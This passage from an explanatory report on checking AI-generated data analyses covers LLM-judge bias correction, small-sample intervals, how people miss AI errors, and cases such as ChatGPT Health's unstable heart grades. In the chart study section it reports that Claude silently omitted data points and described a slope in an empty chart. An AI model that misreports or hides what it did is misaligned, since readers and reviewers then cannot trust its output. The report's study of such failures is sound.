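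Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the district's judge it is about 0.57, so 200 human labels out of 1,000 takeaways give an estimate as precise as about 367 would without the judge, and the interval narrows to roughly 7% to 14%. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge if it is below 0.2.

The labelled items must be a random sample, and nobody should have used them to adjust the judge's instructions. Arawjo recommends at least 30 items for each condition and reports no statistics for fewer than 15. In the district's case, 30 items would include only about three bad takeaways, so it is better to label more.

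A judge's scores need correcting even when they agree closely with people's scores. In Arawjo's simulations on rating scales, uncorrected scores gave the most false positives when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually consider excellent. A judge can rank most texts as people do and still slightly favour one condition, and with enough texts that small bias becomes statistically significant.

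Bias can also hide a real difference, as in this simulated example. A developer adds plain-writing rules to a system that gives feedback on job interviews, and a judge scores 60 responses with the rules and 60 without. The rules make answers shorter, but the judge prefers long ones. Its scores put the new version 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale (interval −1.15 to 0.98). After a correction based on 15 human labels per version, the new version is 1.43 points ahead (0.53 to 2.32). The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83, which would seem reassuring despite the bias.

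### Intervals for small evaluations

Many teams can build only a few dozen test items, and the usual methods for calculating a confidence interval can fail at that size. Arawjo compared methods in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate based on 15 to 100 items. For the difference between two versions of the same yes-or-no items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval.

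Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that draws new samples from the existing results and measures how much they vary. Its intervals were almost always too narrow. For paired yes-or-no results, no version of it reached the stated 95% coverage, even with 100 items. The problem is clearest when a test finds no failures in 30 outputs. Every new sample also contains none, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11%.

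An accurate interval often shows that a test is too small to tell which option is better. Arawjo tried eight prompts for sorting support tickets on 120 tickets, then simulated smaller tests using subsets of them. With 20 tickets, the highest-scoring prompt was an inferior one 43% of the time. The recommended intervals ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of these 20-ticket tests, compared with 97% of tests with 80 tickets.

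## What readers and reviewers catch

Testing won't remove every bad takeaway, so readers will have to notice some errors unaided. Most people know they should check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the US for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), and 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking its output, about three-quarters said they check at least some of the time. But researchers who watched people use a chatbot saw much less checking.

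### Charts that novices accepted

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training or experience in making charts to analyse a table of films or cars using ChatGPT. Each did three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better, and wrote down three to five insights per task. They had no time limit.

Researchers with experience in chart design then examined all 178 charts. They judged 22 unusable and another 20 barely informative. The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws each, most often missing units, unsuitable labels and truncated axes. For 33 charts, ChatGPT's interpretation went beyond what the chart showed or was hard to confirm from it.

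Participants wrote down 11 false insights. They copied none of these from ChatGPT, so a reviewer who checked only ChatGPT's sentences would have missed them all. Ten came from charts that the researchers had marked as cluttered, badly designed or hard to use.

In 60 sessions, participants made only three attempts to verify the data or calculations. They rated their confidence in the results at 3.7 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.9. In interviews, many said they trusted ChatGPT because it followed their instructions or because the charts looked clear. Several had doubts about its accuracy but still rarely checked.

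Two participants got line charts of film budgets and earnings over time that looked almost identical, except that the trends were opposite. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one participant and added them up for the other. Total spending can rise while the average film gets cheaper if studios make more films. Neither participant could have seen the problem without knowing which calculation ChatGPT had used.

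Participants who noticed a problem couldn't always fix it, and 11 of 16 attempts to remove clutter failed. Participants who specified or questioned the design didn't get charts with detectably fewer flaws than those who left the decisions to ChatGPT.

The participants were 18 to 30 years old and had nothing at stake, and no comparison group made charts without AI. Many of the flaws, such as a missing unit, might not change a reader's conclusion. When Lee and colleagues gave the opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the charts had fewer flaws. But Claude sometimes left out data points without disclosing it, and once described a "strong downward slope" in an empty chart.

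### Warnings, payment and expertise

People still miss errors in an AI's analysis after being warned to expect them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), ten marketing and sales professionals looked for faults in eight analyses by Llama 3.1. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Participants didn't consistently catch any of the faults, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

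The participants found it especially hard to notice what was missing. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored the time of year, which people in marketing know matters. They did better with visible errors. In a task to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, the model tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed.

In a second survey, the researchers laid out the analysis in clearly separated steps, and eight of nine people noticed the pricing error. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine did. These groups are too small to establish which layout is best, but the results suggest that extra technical detail can make errors harder to notice.

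Experts can catch many errors in text about their own work. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, clinicians' corrections cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described treatments nobody had carried out. Five of the six doctors who used that draft removed the false treatments, but the least experienced left them in.

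The same audit found six omissions. When the doctors wrote notes on those cases without AI, they left out the same item 58% of the time, so the missing details may not have mattered much. A reviewer therefore needs to know which omissions count as errors.

### Source passages and model explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what information best helps people judge whether an AI answer is true. They had 162 people check 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had planted plausible errors in an average of 30% of the answers. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw another model's explanation of the answer.

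| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as true | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The fourth row follows from the two above it. If 30% of the answers are wrong, then

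wrong answers caught = (correct judgements − answers accepted + 0.30) ÷ 0.60

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in errors caught was too large for that. People who saw explanations accepted nearly every correct answer and most of the wrong ones.

Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rare. If only 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the group with explanations would judge about 95% of answers correctly, compared with 90% for the group with the full article. The group with explanations would still miss more than half of the errors.

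The three groups were about equally accurate on single facts, such as where a study took place, but people with the full article did better than people with explanations on lists and summaries, including the main finding. Most takeaways are more like these lists and summaries than single facts.

The researchers' prompt probably made the explanations more harmful. They asked the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants to expect an opinion on whether the answer was correct. A model told to look for errors might help more.

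Still, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its sources answered correctly 31.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for people who saw only an explanation and 23.1% for people who saw both. So adding an explanation may undo some of the benefit of showing sources. Neither experiment used data tables, and people may behave differently with them.

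### An F for heart health

*I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, a Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, is about an early version of ChatGPT Health. In January 2026, Fowler gave the service ten years of data from his watch, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. When he asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, ChatGPT gave him an F.

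When Fowler questioned the grade, ChatGPT called it a blunt reading of data from the device alone and suggested connecting his medical records. He did, and the grade rose to a D. He then repeated the question several times and got grades ranging from F to B. ChatGPT sometimes left out his age, his sex or recent vital signs, and didn't always use the blood tests it could access.

Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless" and objected to two of the measurements behind it:

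- **VO2 max.** This is the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly takes a treadmill and a mask, so the watch only estimates it. Apple says it has validated its fitness measures, but independent researchers found that the estimates were 13% too low on average.
- **Heart-rate variability.** Topol considers the watch's figures too imprecise to be the main basis for a grade.

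ChatGPT had also warned of a "notable increase" in Fowler's resting heart rate. The chart he asked for showed large jumps each time he switched to a new watch, so the change may have come from the devices and not from his heart. The district would have a similar problem if it compared pass rates before and after a change of exam.

Anthropic's Claude gave Fowler a C, and later grades between C and B−. He thought it also relied too much on the VO2 max estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic both said their products can't replace doctors or provide a diagnosis. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the large swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently in each conversation. It said it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' answers naturally vary. Apple said it hadn't worked directly with either company on the products.

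MedCity News's *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* contrasts Fowler's experience with a much better one. Amy Gleason is an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare. A clinical trial had rejected her daughter, who has a rare autoimmune disease, because of ulcerative colitis. ChatGPT Health examined the daughter's records and suggested that she had a different form of colitis, which wouldn't exclude her from the trial. It also found an old biopsy note recommending a check for autoimmune disease, which Gleason said everyone had missed.

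Gleason expects the models to keep improving and thinks patients should use them together with a doctor. Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, called the tools useful but expects the best ones for patients to be more personalized than a general chatbot.

The two experiences are compatible because the requests differed. Gleason's daughter asked for a trial and got claims about particular records, which a doctor could check, while Fowler asked for a grade that has no standard definition. He liked using the service to make plots and answer narrower questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children.

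Fowler's test shows that the service could give very different verdicts on the same person, a fault readers can recognize without knowing the correct grade. It can't show how often this happens, or whether the version OpenAI released to US users in July still does it. Nobody measured Fowler's VO2 max, so the error in his own estimate is unknown.

Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that harm from AI health guidance leaves no record outside the platform and that users have no way to report it. A rate therefore has to come from a systematic test, not from more anecdotes. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports on one such test, a study in *Nature* that found safety gaps in 17% of summaries by Google's health agent. That figure is for a different product, so the rate for ChatGPT Health is still missing.

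Fowler also investigated because the F alarmed him. If his first grade had been a B, he might have had no reason to ask again or call his doctor. Topol warned that the same randomness could reassure people who are unwell.

### Blood-test ranges without the patient

In a second case that month, the Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that the ranges vary with age, sex and ethnicity. The main concern was false reassurance. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) explains that someone with serious liver disease could read such a summary, conclude that they are healthy, and not seek care.

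Google removed the summaries for some of the searches, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". But the British Liver Trust found that slightly reworded searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced them. Google told reporters that it doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

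This fault is harder to notice than Fowler's F. A reader could find the same range on a reliable website and conclude that the summary was right. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes a systematic check of claims against their cited sources, which didn't support about one in nine. A range copied correctly from its source would pass that check, even without the context that a patient needs.

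### What to show a reviewer

These studies test only parts of a review, so a complete procedure has to rely on judgment as well as their evidence. The table lists what the district could show beside each takeaway.

| Information | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The table rows and counts behind each figure | Source passages helped people catch more errors than model explanations did | Evidence, but from text |
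| The main steps of the analysis, including excluded rows and whether figures are averages or totals | Separate steps helped people notice the pricing error; undisclosed choices reversed the film trends | Evidence from small studies |
| Changes in how anyone collected the data | New watches coincided with jumps in Fowler's heart rate | One case |
| The number of comparisons, taken from the code's log | Reviewers who saw only the chosen analysis approved most of the selectively reported ones | Evidence of the problem; judgment that the number helps |
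| Verdicts from several runs | Fowler discovered the instability by asking again | One case, plus the repeated-run experiments |
| A list of facts the takeaway must include | People often overlook what is missing | Evidence of the problem; judgment that a list helps |
| The code | A specialist can find mistakes that a description hides | Judgment |

The code should be linked rather than included in full, because most readers can't use it and it would crowd out the rest. For an important question, the district could show the distribution of results from many runs instead of the few repeated verdicts.

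The reviewer should decide before seeing any explanation from the model. The two experiments on explanations support withholding them at first, though neither tested this order. Afterwards, asking the model to reconsider its causal claims could turn up objections that the reviewer missed.

### What a person must approve

Having people review every claim would take too long. People checking claims against three paragraphs took 33 seconds per claim. At that speed, a takeaway with seven claims would take about four minutes, and 100 such takeaways would take more than six hours. The district needs to save reviewers' time for claims that code can't check. The division of work below between code and reviewers is a judgment based on which errors code can detect.

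| Claim | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "124 of the 200 tutored pupils passed." | Automatic, if code confirms the figures and a person has approved the standard wording |
| Inferential | "The evidence for a difference is unclear." | Automatic, if code applies a decision rule that a person approved in advance |
| Causal | "Tutoring raised the pass rate." | A person who knows how pupils came to be in their groups |
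| Contextual | "New practice papers explain the gap." | A person who has checked the outside source |
| Advisory | "Offer tutoring to every pupil." | The person responsible for the decision |

The blood-test case shows why automatic publication needs both correct figures and standard wording that includes the facts readers need to interpret them. For the tutoring table, the district could use its existing takeaway for parents. Code would update the numbers and would include the remark about chance only when required under the decision rule.

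Any verdict about one person's health should go to a clinician. A takeaway should also go to a person if the exam or the data collection method has changed, if repeated runs disagree, or if a required fact is missing. These triggers are judgments too, so the district should adjust them as it learns which errors get through.

Reviewers may look harder at alarming results than at welcome ones, as Fowler's case suggests. The district could therefore send a random sample of the automatic takeaways for review, including those that report good news. Nobody in these studies tested this safeguard.

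The reviewers need testing too. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) recommends measuring whether users can identify consequential errors, because explanations and uncertainty indicators don't guarantee that they will. The district could add 20 takeaways with known errors to the review queue and make sure none is published. Twenty errors would give only a rough catch rate, as the 21 bad takeaways did for the model judge, and omissions again need a separate rate.
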